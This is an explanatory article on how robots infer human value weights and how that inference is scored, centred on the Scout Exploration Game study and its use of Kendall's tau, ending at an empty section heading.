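# Measuring whether a robot's inferred values match a human's true values

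## Values as weights on goals

Value alignment is the problem of getting a machine to act on what the people it works for care about. Robotics researchers often study a narrow, measurable version of this problem, in which a robot estimates how much a person cares about each of a task's several goals, usually from what the person does while the two work together. Experimenters then compare the robot's estimate with the person's "true" values and report a number for how well they match. The meaning of that number depends on how the experimenters represent values, usually as a list of weights.

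*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment called the Scout Exploration Game, in which a robot scouts unknown ground for a human commander. The robot can hurry to its destination, explore more of the map, inspect devices that might be bombs, or collect resources. It can't do all of these fully, because every detour takes time. Only the commander knows how much each goal matters.

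To choose between plans, the robot needs a number for how well each plan serves each goal. This number is called a feature, and it measures a property of the plan, such as time saved or area explored. Suppose every feature runs from 0 to 1, and the robot can either dash straight across the map or sweep it slowly. Two possible commanders weigh the goals differently.

| Goal | Dash | Sweep | Weight for a hurried commander | Weight for a bomb-wary commander |
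|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time saved | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Area explored | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Devices inspected | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Resources collected | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each of the last two columns is a value vector, a list of numbers for how much each goal of the task matters to someone. A reward function is a rule that gives a number to what the robot does, and the simplest kind multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

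R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

Here w is the value vector and φ (phi) is the list of features. For the hurried commander, the dash scores 0.54 + 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.61 and the sweep scores 0.45. For the bomb-wary commander, the dash scores 0.22 and the sweep scores 0.69. The plans are the same for both commanders, so the ranking reverses only because the weights differ.

Two more terms come up constantly. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that a robot goes through when it carries out a plan. A policy is more general: a rule that gives the robot an action, or a probability for each action, in every state it might meet. Because chance plays a part in most tasks, one policy can produce many trajectories. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore score a policy by the feature totals it produces on average, with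 later steps counting for less, and multiply those averages by the weights. (Yuan and colleagues call the commander's weights a "value function". In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns by trial and error to collect reward, that phrase usually means the total reward a policy can expect from a given state, which is something else.)

A weighted sum lets a large gain on a minor goal make up for a small loss on a major one. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who cares twice as much about time as about fuel. A city route scores −1.8 on time and −2.0 on fuel, and a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 and 1, the totals are −5.6 and −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway even though it is slower. They warn that such results depend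 on the units. If fuel is measured in a unit twice as large, the fuel scores become −1.0 and −0.6, and the same weights give totals of −4.6 and −4.8, so the driver takes the city route instead. "Time matters twice as much" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale of the features, and the same is true of any weight in the table above.

### The task value space

Yuan and colleagues represent the importance of the four goals as weights that sum to 1. The task value space is the set of all value vectors possible for a given list of goals. Here it has three dimensions, because any three weights determine the fourth. If no weight can be negative, the space is a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners and four triangular faces. Each corner represents a person who cares about only one goal, and each face represents everyone who gives one particular goal no weight. The robots in the game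 start at the centre, where all four weights are 0.25.

The space of possible weights is a triangle for three goals and a line segment for two. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) uses two goals. Its robot advises a person who trades off health against time, and because the two weights sum to 1, the robot only has to learn one of them.

The weights are set to sum to 1 because multiplying them all by the same positive constant doesn't change which plan is best. Doubling the hurried commander's weights, for example, changes the scores to 1.22 and 0.90, and the dash still scores higher. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that positive scaling of any reward function preserves the order of all trajectories. So (0.6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (6,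 1, 2, 1) describe the same priorities. Without normalisation, meaning an agreed fixed size for the weights, an experimenter could report a large gap between two vectors that rank every plan the same way.

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number preserves the ranking of plans, but adding the same number to every weight can change it. Adding 0.5 to each of the hurried commander's weights moves the sweep ahead of the dash, 1.55 to 1.36. Normalisation also discards how strongly somebody cares overall. A commander who is passionate about the mission and one who barely minds how it goes get the same vector if their weights are in the same proportions.

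*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) uses another convention. It requires only that the geometric length of the weight vector be at most 1, so weights can be negative and the possible vectors form a ball. A distance of 0.3 in that ball isn't equivalent to a distance of 0.3 in the tetrahedron.

### How a robot infers the weights

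A robot can't observe weights. It can observe choices, and it needs some assumption to get from one to the other. If people always chose the best option by their own values, a single slip would rule out their true value vector for good. Most of this research therefore uses the noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. For two options A and B,

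P(A) = exp(β·R(A)) / (exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B)))

The coefficient β (beta) sets how reliably the chooser picks the better option. At β = 0 both options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of choosing the better one approaches 1. For the hurried commander, the dash scores 0.16 higher than the alternative, so at β = 5 the probability of choosing it is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.16)), or about 0.69. At β = 20 it would be 0.96. The bomb-wary commander would choose the dash about 9% of the time at β = 5.

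The robot works backwards from a person's choices to infer their values. Suppose it thinks the two commanders equally likely and then sees its own commander pick the dash. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is working for the hurried one rises from 50% to 0.69 / (0.69 + 0.09), about 89%. A real system does the same calculation over the whole task value space. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) show that many kinds of human behaviour, including switching the robot off, fit this scheme if we can name the options the person was choosing from.

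In a demonstration, the person does the task and the robot looks for weights under which that behaviour scores well. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because the robot infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives behaviour from a reward function. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly finds the weights under which the expert outscores every policy computed so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights separate the expert from all of these policies by more than a small margin. Some blend of the policies then has nearly the same average features as the expert, and so earns nearly the same reward whatever the true weights are. However, Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that the algorithm may never recover the true weights. Palan and colleagues also note practical problems, since people find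 it hard to steer a robot arm with many joints and don't want their autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves.

In preference learning, the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks one. If the commander prefers the dash, and chooses without error, the true weights must satisfy 0.6w₁ − 0.5w₂ − 0.7w₃ − 0.1w₄ ≥ 0, which puts them on one side of a plane through the task value space. The robot can discard all weights on the other side, and each further comparison adds another constraint. Picking is easier than demonstrating, and the person judges what the robot would do rather than showing what they can manage with a joystick, but each answer reveals only which of the two trajectories they prefer. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) have the robot choose the pairs expected to remove the most volume from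 the space. Palan and colleagues combine the two kinds of evidence, using demonstrations to find the rough region and comparisons to narrow it.

With accept/reject feedback, the person sees one proposal and no alternative. Yuan and colleagues still treat the answer as a comparison, between plans that include the proposal and plans that leave it out, and after each answer they adjust the weights to make that answer more probable. In a simplified example, all weights start at 0.25, so the sweep scores 0.55 and the dash 0.375. The robot proposes the sweep and, at β = 5, predicts a yes with probability 0.71. The hurried commander says no. If the dash is used as the alternative, a small step (a learning rate of 0.05) followed by a correction to bring the total back to 1 moves the weights to about (0.39, 0.19, 0.16, 0.26). The weight on time has risen and the weight on devices has fallen, both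 correctly. The weight on resources has also risen slightly, even though the dash collects fewer of them, only because the correction adds back the weight lost in the step.

A person may also agree with a robot's recommendation because they trust the robot, rather than because the recommendation fits their values. In the model that Bhat and colleagues use, a person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust in it, and otherwise makes a noisy choice of their own. If trust is 0.8 and the robot recommends the dash, the hurried commander agrees 94% of the time and the bomb-wary one 82%, so agreement does little to distinguish them. Refusal is more informative, because the bomb-wary commander is about three times as likely to refuse at any level of trust short of complete.

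The choice of β affects how well a robot infers the weights. Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the weights, so doubling every weight and halving β leaves them unchanged. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when the size of rewards is unrestricted, β cannot be estimated without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function that is already known. Making the weights sum to 1 prevents this rescaling, but the assumed β can still be wrong. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that a robot infers the reward poorly when it wrongly treats its demonstrator as rational, and that learning β from the person's behaviour gives better estimates even for many systematic biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) reports that standard practice still keeps β fixed, and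 proposes varying it with the likely reliability of each piece of feedback.

Noise in a person's choices can help, because it shows how much better one trajectory is than another. Choices made without error show only which of the two is better, but if someone picks the dash 69% of the time and β is 5, the dash is better by 0.16. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but they stress that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data, and that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

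### What a score compares

Scoring a robot's inferred values requires a representation of those values, a representation of the human's true values, and a rule for comparing the two. Each representation can be a value vector, a ranking of goals, a whole reward function or the behaviour that the values produce. In games and simulations, the experimenters usually supply the human's true values themselves. A consistency score is any number that the comparison produces.

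The choice of comparison rule can change which of two estimates counts as better. Suppose the true values are (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). One robot infers (0.70, 0.20, 0.07, 0.03), which puts all four goals in the right order but greatly exaggerates the weight of the top one. Another infers (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1), which swaps the weights of the top two goals and is otherwise exact. The first estimate is better if the rule compares only the order of goals, but the second is much closer to the true values in straight-line distance (0.14 against 0.35).

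Measuring behaviour can distinguish between estimates that are equally close to the true weights. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) simulate a user who cares equally about short paths and smooth ones, with weights (0.5, 0.5), and test the estimates (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4). Both have a cosine alignment of 0.98 with the true weights, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. When the robot plans a path with each estimate, (0.4, 0.6) loses 0.08 of reward under the user's true weights, while (0.6, 0.4) loses 0.52. When they move the destination, (0.4, 0.6) loses 0.17 and (0.6, 0.4) loses nothing.

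## An experiment that scores inferred values: the Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues had to choose how to represent values and how to compare them when they built the Scout Exploration Game. They made it a browser game because of COVID-19. One person commands three simulated scouts, which start at a base in the bottom right corner of a 20-by-20-tile map and have to find a safe path to the upper left corner. A tile stays hidden until a scout gets close enough to observe it.

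The four goals correspond to things the program can measure: the time taken to reach the destination, the tiles explored, the gold bricks collected, and the suspicious circuits investigated. A circuit is a loop of devices joined by wires, and may be a bomb. Only the scouts act on the map. The commander can't steer them or look under a hidden tile.

Each participant received one of seven value vectors at random before the game began. Four have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except resources. The main text doesn't give the vectors' weights. Equal goals complicate the scoring because they have no correct order for a robot to infer.

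*Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a dissertation by one of the game's designers, describes what the commander sees. One panel shows the assigned weights, which the commander can't change. Another shows the current score on each of the four goals and an overall score that adds them up using those weights. The experiment treats the assigned weights as the true values, whether or not the participant would have chosen them.

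### One round of play

In each round, the scouts observe the map and each proposes a route. The commander accepts or rejects each proposal separately, so there are eight possible sets of answers. The scouts then revise their estimate of the commander's values. Scouts with accepted routes follow them as far as the terrain allows, while scouts with rejected routes replan using the revised estimate and can't propose again in that round. Yuan and colleagues imposed this limit because a commander who could keep refusing until a scout proposed the right route would in effect be controlling the scouts directly.

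The program compares plans by their weighted sums, as in the earlier example of the dash and the sweep. The features describe the state the four goals would be in at the end of the game if the scouts followed the plan. Much of the map is still hidden, so the program simulates each plan on several possible maps and averages the outcomes. Yuan and colleagues count (20 × 20)³, or 64 million, possible joint plans, which is too many to check, so the program searches a smaller set of candidates.

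The scouts propose whichever plan scores best on their current estimate. The robots of Sadigh and colleagues instead choose their comparisons roughly by how much they would learn from the answer. Yuan and colleagues decided against this because the most informative proposal is usually the one the robot is least sure about, and they expected such proposals to make the scouts look unreliable. Proposing the best current plan also shows the commander what the scouts believe. If all three routes ignore suspicious devices and the commander cares about bombs, the commander can see that the scouts' estimate is wrong.

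The experiment tracks three value vectors. The first is the user's true values, shown on the commander's screen. The second is the robot's estimate of those values, which all three scouts share. The third is the user's estimate of the robot's current values, which participants report every two rounds by setting four sliders. The scouts never use the slider answers.

The paper defines success as closing two gaps: one between the robot's estimate and the true values, and one between the user's picture of the robot and the robot's actual estimate. Its overview diagram marks both gaps with δ, defined as the "distance between values in the task value space", without a formula. The first gap shows whether the robot has learned what the commander cares about. The slider answers are more relevant to whether people understand and trust the robot.

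### From an answer to new weights

The scouts begin with equal weights and interpret each answer with the noisy-choice model:

P(accept) = exp(β₁·w·φ₊) / (exp(β₁·w·φ₊) + exp(β₁·w·φ₋))

Here w is the current estimate, φ₊ stands for the features of the candidate plans that include the route, and φ₋ for the features of those that don't. (The published definition adds up the features in each group of plans instead of averaging them. Taken literally, with positive features, that would favour whichever group happens to contain more plans, so the program presumably corrects for group size somewhere.)

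The program then moves the weights along the gradient, the direction that most increases the probability of the commander's answers. Yuan and colleagues write it as a difference between the features the user chose and the features the model expected. The update simplifies to this:

w ← w + η·β₁·Σ (a − p)·(φ₊ − φ₋)

The sum runs over the three proposals. For each proposal, a is 1 if the commander accepted it and 0 if not, and p is the model's predicted probability of acceptance. The learning rate is η (eta). The difference a − p measures how surprising the commander's decision was. In the earlier example, the scouts gave the sweep a 71% chance of acceptance, so a refusal moves the weights more than twice as far as an acceptance does.

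A step like this can produce weights that are negative or no longer sum to 1. The program therefore projects the result back onto the region of valid weights, replacing it with the nearest valid vector. When the hurried commander refuses the sweep, the step gives (0.36, 0.16, 0.13, 0.23), which sums to about 0.88. The projection adds 0.03 to each weight, giving the (0.39, 0.19, 0.16, 0.26) from the earlier example.

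Yuan and colleagues call this kind of inference level-1 theory of mind, where theory of mind is the ability to work out what somebody else believes or wants. At this level, the scouts assume that the commander judges each plan on its merits. Level-2 theory of mind adds the assumption that the commander knows the scouts are learning and picks answers that will teach them. Yuan and colleagues compare this to ordinary conversation. Someone who says they like warm coffee implies that they don't like it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". In the same way, the scouts can learn from the answers the commander could have given but didn't.

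The model of a teaching commander is

q(answers) ∝ exp(−β₂·‖w′ − w*‖²)

where w* is the true value vector and w′ is the estimate the scouts would reach after those answers. The double bars with the square denote squared Euclidean distance: take the difference between the two vectors on each goal, square it, and add up the four results. The closer a set of answers would bring the scouts to the truth, the more likely the commander is to give it, and β₂ sets how strongly.

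A commander who is teaching the scouts can refuse a plan that the commander likes. Suppose the scouts have overshot and put 0.85 on time and 0.05 on each of the other three, while the hurried commander's true weights are 0.6 on time, 0.1 on exploration, 0.2 on devices and 0.1 on resources. The scouts propose the dash, and the only alternative is the sweep. The dash is the better plan under the true weights, and at β = 5 the noisy-choice model gives it a 69% chance of acceptance. But with the same learning rate of 0.05 as before, and ignoring the projection, accepting would raise the squared distance between the estimate and the truth from 0.09 to about 0.10, while refusing would cut it to about 0.02, so a commander who wants to correct the scouts should refuse.

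The scouts can't compute q exactly, because it depends on the true values they are trying to find. They use a stand-in for w*, namely the estimate they have just reached by the level-1 update. The full update is then

w ← w + η·g + 2·β₂·η²·(g − average g)

where g is the level-1 gradient for the answers the commander gave, and the average runs over all eight sets of answers the commander could have given, weighted by q. With a single proposal, the extra term only lengthens the step. If the hurried commander refuses the sweep and β₂ is 10, the weights move to about (0.45, 0.17, 0.11, 0.27) instead of (0.39, 0.19, 0.16, 0.26). With three proposals the term can also change the direction of the step, because it changes how much each answer counts relative to the other two.

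The teaching model comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a paper on machine learning in general. From a small batch of training examples, the teacher picks the one that will bring the learner's parameters closest to the correct ones, again by squared Euclidean distance. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that a learner who takes this selection into account learns faster than one who treats the examples as random. Related approaches also treat the two sides as players in a cooperative game. In *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues note that researchers often model value alignment this way, using cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

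The teacher in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* either knows the learner's parameters or gets a report from the learner in every round that lets her track its progress. A commander in the Scout Exploration Game sees only the proposals, drawn as three lines on a map, and any explanation that comes with them. To teach as the model assumes, the commander would have to work out the scouts' current weights and how each set of answers would change them. Some participants may have done something like this by instinct, but it's a demanding assumption.

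The algorithm and the evaluation also measure closeness differently. The teaching model uses squared distance between weights, whereas Yuan and colleagues score the results with Kendall's tau, which compares only the order of the goals. In the example above, one refusal moves the scouts from equal weights to (0.45, 0.17, 0.11, 0.27), which cuts the squared distance to the hurried commander's true values from 0.17 to 0.06. The scouts now correctly rank time first, but they get the rest of the order wrong and put devices last, when the commander ranks them second. This is because the sweep happened to bundle devices with exploration, and the commander could only refuse them together. More answers might correct the order, but no part of the algorithm directly tries to match it.

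### What the scouts learned

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on psychology students at two University of California campuses, who took part for course credit. The students had to pass a test on the rules before playing, and were randomly assigned to three groups that differed only in what the scouts told them. In the proposal-only group, the scouts proposed a route, such as the blue path, without giving a reason. In the brief-explanation group, they also gave the route's main advantage, such as being among the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. In the full-explanation group, they also explained what the route would sacrifice and how their weights were changing.

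| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the rules test | 56 | 53 | 58 |
| Left after attention checks | 49 | 47 | 52 |
| Left after removal of outliers | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average minutes of play | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |
| Kendall's tau, robot's estimate against true values | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. The authors used analysis of variance, a test for differences among several group averages, and found that the groups differed at all four points checked, which were a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the game, and at the end (p < 0.001 each time). They found no difference between brief and full explanations. But a gap of 0.1 would be easy to miss with 45 people in each group,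 so the result doesn't show that the two are equally good.

The scouts learned quickly and then stopped improving. At three answers a round, a typical participant gave between 46 and 49 yes-or-no answers. The group differences had appeared a quarter of the way through, after about a dozen answers, and Yuan and colleagues report that the robot's score had converged by then. A shortage of feedback therefore can't fully explain why tau stayed at 0.5 or below. The way the scouts choose proposals may be part of the reason. Once their best plans are good enough for the commander to accept, further acceptances reveal little about the order of the less important goals. A robot that asked about plans it was unsure about might have kept learning longer, though the experiment doesn't test this.

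Yuan and colleagues describe the scouts as "correctly ranking at least 60% of goals' importance" by the same early point. This figure probably comes from tau. Without ties, a tau of 0.2 means that 60% of the pairs of goals are in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Likewise, a tau of 0.5 means 75%, or between four and five of the six pairs. BIGAI's *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, an account from a Beijing institute that took part in the research, goes further and claims that the robot aligned with the user's value function as early as 25% into the game. "Aligned" is an overstatement, because the robot has learned something about its commander's values but still gets a quarter of the pairs wrong.

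All three groups also improved significantly between the start and the end of the game. This is a weak test because the scouts start with equal weights, and so with no ranking. If everyone's starting score was set to zero, the test only checks whether the final scores are above zero on average.

The test statistics do give a rough idea of how often the scouts failed. For the proposal-only group, t is 2.85 with 45 people, which implies an average improvement of about 0.42 standard deviations. If the final scores follow a bell curve, around a third of the games in that group ended with a negative tau, so the scouts' ranking was closer to the reverse of the commander's ranking than to the ranking itself. The same calculation gives about 7% for brief explanations and 4% for full ones. These estimates come from summary figures and depend on tau starting at zero, but they suggest that explanations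 helped largely by preventing bad failures.

The scouts used the same inference algorithm in every group, so explanations can only have helped by changing the commanders' answers. They could have made those answers less noisy, since a commander who can't tell whether a blue line saves time or explores more of the map will answer less reliably than one who has been told. Yuan and colleagues put more weight on another mechanism, in which explanations show commanders the scouts' current estimate and so help them correct it. Their results fit that mechanism less well, because commanders given full explanations understood the scouts' values better than those given brief ones, but the scouts didn't learn detectably more from them. They suggest that these commanders may have been overloaded, or that eight possible sets of answers are too few to express what they understood. It seems at least as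 likely that one sentence about what a route was good for provided most of the benefit. Full explanations also made the game about ten minutes longer.

Using the same algorithm for all three groups was the right design for a study of explanations, but it left nothing to compare the algorithm against. Yuan and colleagues write that their results verify the algorithm's effectiveness, but the differences among the groups can't show whether the teaching model contributes anything. Testing that would require running some games with the level-1 update alone.

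### Who the analysis left out

Two rounds of exclusions produced the equal groups of 45. Of the 167 students who passed the rules test, 19 were excluded for failing an attention check during play, which left 148. Such exclusions are routine, and the losses were similar across the groups (7, 6 and 6).

Yuan and colleagues then removed another 13 people as outliers based on their alignment scores. They dropped anyone whose score, at any stage of the game, was more than 1.5 interquartile ranges below the 25th percentile or above the 75th. (The interquartile range is the distance between those two percentiles.) This removed 4 people (8%) from the proposal-only group, 2 (4%) from the brief-explanation group and 7 (13%) from the full-explanation group. The full-explanation group had the best result and also lost the largest share of its members.

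Removing outliers makes sense when extreme values are likely to be errors, such as a four-minute reaction time from a distracted participant. In this experiment, a very low tau means the robot misread its commander, and how often that happens is part of what the experiment is supposed to measure. The rule also treats good and bad games differently. If the middle half of a group scores between 0.33 and 0.67, the cut-offs are about −0.18 and 1.18. Since tau can't exceed 1, only low-scoring games can be removed. Removing them raises the average and shrinks the spread, which makes differences between groups look more reliable.

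The main result probably holds despite these exclusions. In the worst case, all seven people dropped from the full-explanation group would have scored −1 and all four dropped from the proposal-only group would have scored 1. On the rounded figures, the averages would then be about 0.30 and 0.27, leaving full explanations barely ahead, and the real scores are very unlikely to have been that extreme. A more realistic −0.3 for each of the seven would leave the full-explanation average at 0.39. The exclusions therefore cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its direction. They also cast doubt on how dependable the scouts were, because the published scores omit some of the games that would show this.

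A smaller problem is that the results figure's caption and the statistics section both say the group comparisons use paired t-tests, which are for two measurements of the same person. The groups contain different people, so the comparisons need a test for independent samples. The statistics section also says that the t-test assumes independent samples, and Gao describes the same test, so the mistake is probably in the wording, not the calculations.

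Other researchers may be able to check all this directly. Yuan and colleagues say they have deposited their code and data, and the public record, *Dataset from: In-situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (2022), lists an archive of about 80 megabytes with a short readme file. If the archive includes the 13 excluded games, repeating the comparison with all 148 participants would show how much the outlier rule affects the result. Researchers could also compute the distance between the weights at the end of each game and see whether it picks out the same best groups as tau.

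Yuan and colleagues write that better alignment can improve team performance, but they leave validating that effect to future work, along with trying the system on physical robots and a wider range of tasks. The overall score on the commander's screen already measures how well the scouts served the values they were trying to infer, because it adds up the results on the four goals using the true weights. The article does not compare final scores across the three groups, or between games with high and low tau. Either comparison would show whether getting the order of the goals right affected the commander's results.

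## Comparing the order of goals: Kendall's tau

To score a game, Yuan and colleagues rank the four goals by their true weights and again by the scouts' estimated weights, then compute Kendall's tau between the two rankings. Kendall (1938) proposed this coefficient in *A new measure of rank correlation*, describing it as easy to calculate and as having a natural interpretation. Its calculation involves checking, for each pair of goals, whether both rankings put the same goal first. Four goals make six pairs, and in general n goals make n(n − 1)/2.

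A pair of goals is concordant if both value vectors give more weight to the same goal, and discordant if they favour different goals. If either vector weights the two goals equally, the pair is tied. With C concordant pairs and D discordant ones, Kendall's original coefficient, now called tau-a, is

tau-a = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Suppose a commander's true values are 0.4 for time, 0.3 for exploration, 0.2 for devices and 0.1 for resources, and the scouts infer 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3.

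| Pair | True weights | Inferred weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, exploration | 0.4 > 0.3 | 0.4 > 0.2 | Concordant |
| Time, devices | 0.4 > 0.2 | 0.4 > 0.1 | Concordant |
| Time, resources | 0.4 > 0.1 | 0.4 > 0.3 | Concordant |
| Exploration, devices | 0.3 > 0.2 | 0.2 > 0.1 | Concordant |
| Exploration, resources | 0.3 > 0.1 | 0.2 < 0.3 | Discordant |
| Devices, resources | 0.2 > 0.1 | 0.1 < 0.3 | Discordant |

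Tau is (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33. Both errors occur because the scouts rank resources second instead of last.

Without ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2. The formula also holds for averages, so the game's group averages of 0.2 to 0.5 mean that, on average, 60% to 75% of pairs were in the right order.

These are percentages of pairs, which can differ a lot from percentages of goals. If the scouts swap the top two goals and also swap the bottom two, every goal is in the wrong place, yet four of the six pairs are still in the right order.

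### Seven possible scores

With four goals, turning one concordant pair into a discordant one lowers tau by 1/3, so without ties tau can take only seven values. The four goals have 24 possible orders, and *Triangle of Mahonian numbers T(n,k)*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists how many of them produce each value.

| Tau | Pairs in the wrong order | Number of orders | Chance that a random ranking scores this or higher |
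|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.67 | 1 | 3 | 17% |
| 0.33 | 2 | 5 | 38% |
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 63% |
| −0.33 | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| −0.67 | 5 | 3 | 96% |
| −1 | 6 | 1 | 100% |

A robot that guessed at random would score 0.67 or more one time in six. Even a perfect score in a single game isn't strong evidence, because guessing would produce one 1 time in 24. A complete reversal is equally likely, so a two-sided test on one game can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

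Averages over many games are much more informative. The score of a random ranking of four goals has a standard deviation of 0.49, so the average of 45 such scores would fall between about −0.14 and 0.14 in 95% of experiments. The lowest group average in the Scout Exploration Game, 0.2, is above that range.

Adding goals to the list also makes a high tau harder to reach by guessing. The chance of reaching 0.67 by guessing falls to one in 24 with five goals and one in 36 with six. With three goals, a guess is perfect one time in six, and with two goals tau can only be 1 or −1, so a guess is perfect half the time.

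### When goals are equally important

At least two of the game's seven value vectors contain ties, and others may have them among their minor goals. Suppose a commander's true values are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the scouts infer (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The true values differ only between time and each of the other three goals, and the scouts order all three of those pairs correctly. But tau-a divides by all six pairs of goals, so the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

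A later version, tau-b, adjusts for ties. Kendall (1945), in *The treatment of ties in ranking problems*, is the source that SciPy, a scientific computing library for the Python language, cites for its definition:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + T)(C + D + U))

Here T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and U is the number tied only in the second. The formula leaves out pairs tied in both rankings. For the commander above, C is 3, D is 0, T is 3 and U is 0, which gives 3/√(6 × 3), or 0.71.

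Tau-b still penalises the scouts for separating goals that the commander weighs equally. That's reasonable when the inferred weights are 0.3 and 0.1, since the scouts believe in a difference that doesn't exist. But the penalty is the same if they infer 0.101 and 0.099. An algorithm that nudges weights by small amounts will rarely make two of them exactly equal, so in practice 0.71 is usually the highest score available for this commander. (The projection step could create some ties by cutting two weights down to the same minimum.)

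The scouts' starting estimate gives every goal a weight of 0.25, so all six pairs are tied and both C and D are zero. Tau-a is then 0, but tau-b is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

A program can also break ties before it computes tau. If it sorts the goals by weight and numbers them from 1 to 4, goals with equal weights get different ranks, perhaps based only on their position in a list. The table shows each method's result for the same true values of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

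| Inferred values | Tau-a | Tau-b | Tau after breaking ties by list position |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0 | Undefined | 1 |

The last column is nearly meaningless. The first two estimates have different scores there only because one happens to match the order of the list, and scouts that have learned nothing get a perfect score.

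These differences are large because the list is short. ircor's *tau* (2019), the manual page for an R package that compares rankings, includes an example with ten items in which rounding the estimated scores creates one tie. Tau-a is then 0.222 and tau-b is 0.225, a negligible difference.

Ties in the true values also change which scores a random ranking can get and how likely each one is. When one goal dominates and the rest are equal, the score depends only on where the scouts place the dominant goal, so a random ranking gets the highest possible score one time in four. Kendall's 1938 probabilities don't cover this case. *The distribution of Kendall tau-coefficient of rank correlation in rankings containing ties* (Sillitto, 1947) gives the maximum score and the probabilities for comparisons in which only one ranking has ties.

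If ties among the true weights are real, as they are when the experimenter assigns the weights, it is better to divide by the number of pairs whose true weights differ. Statisticians call this version Somers' D. In the example, it equals 1 for any estimate that puts time first and 0 for the uniform estimate.

### What the ties do to the published scores

The main text of Yuan and colleagues' article doesn't specify a variant of tau or a rule for ties. It also omits the weights in the seven value vectors, so readers can't work out from it how high the scores could have gone. For a rough calculation of how much this matters, suppose the four vectors with a dominant goal look like (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), the two with a pair of equal goals look like (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1), and the last one splits its weight equally among all goals except resources. Suppose also that participants received the seven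 vectors equally often and that the scouts' estimates contain no ties.

| | If true values had no ties | Tau-b with these ties | Tau-a with these ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible average | 1 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Real differences ordered correctly, proposal only (0.2) | 60% | 64% | 68% |
| Brief explanation (0.4) | 70% | 77% | 87% |
| Full explanation (0.5) | 75% | 84% | 96% |

Under the last interpretation, the scouts in the best group learned nearly everything that could be learned about the order, whereas under the first they got a quarter of the order wrong.

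The published comparison between the start and the end of the game includes all 45 people in each group, so the program must have given the uniform starting estimate some score, most simply zero. It can't have broken ties by list position in both rankings, because with the assumed vectors the scouts would then have started at an average above 0.2, and the proposal-only group could not have improved to 0.2.

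The reported results also fit poorly with tau-a and this many ties. If the starting score was zero, the reported t statistic implies a standard deviation of about 0.3 for the full-explanation group. But the highest available score would be 0.55, so an average of 0.5 would mean that most games got that score. The outlier rule would also have removed many of the lower scores, so a standard deviation as large as 0.3 would be unlikely.

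It seems more likely that the scores are tau-b with undefined scores set to zero, and that the true values had fewer ties than assumed here. If so, the scouts in the best group correctly ordered roughly 75% to 85% of the pairs of goals whose true values differed. The comparison between groups is more reliable than any of these percentages, because Yuan and colleagues assigned the value vectors at random and presumably scored every group the same way.

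A later paper, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025), avoids the ambiguity by naming tau-b and writing out its terms for ties. It uses tau-b to compare rankings of trajectories instead of goals.

### Other scores based on rank

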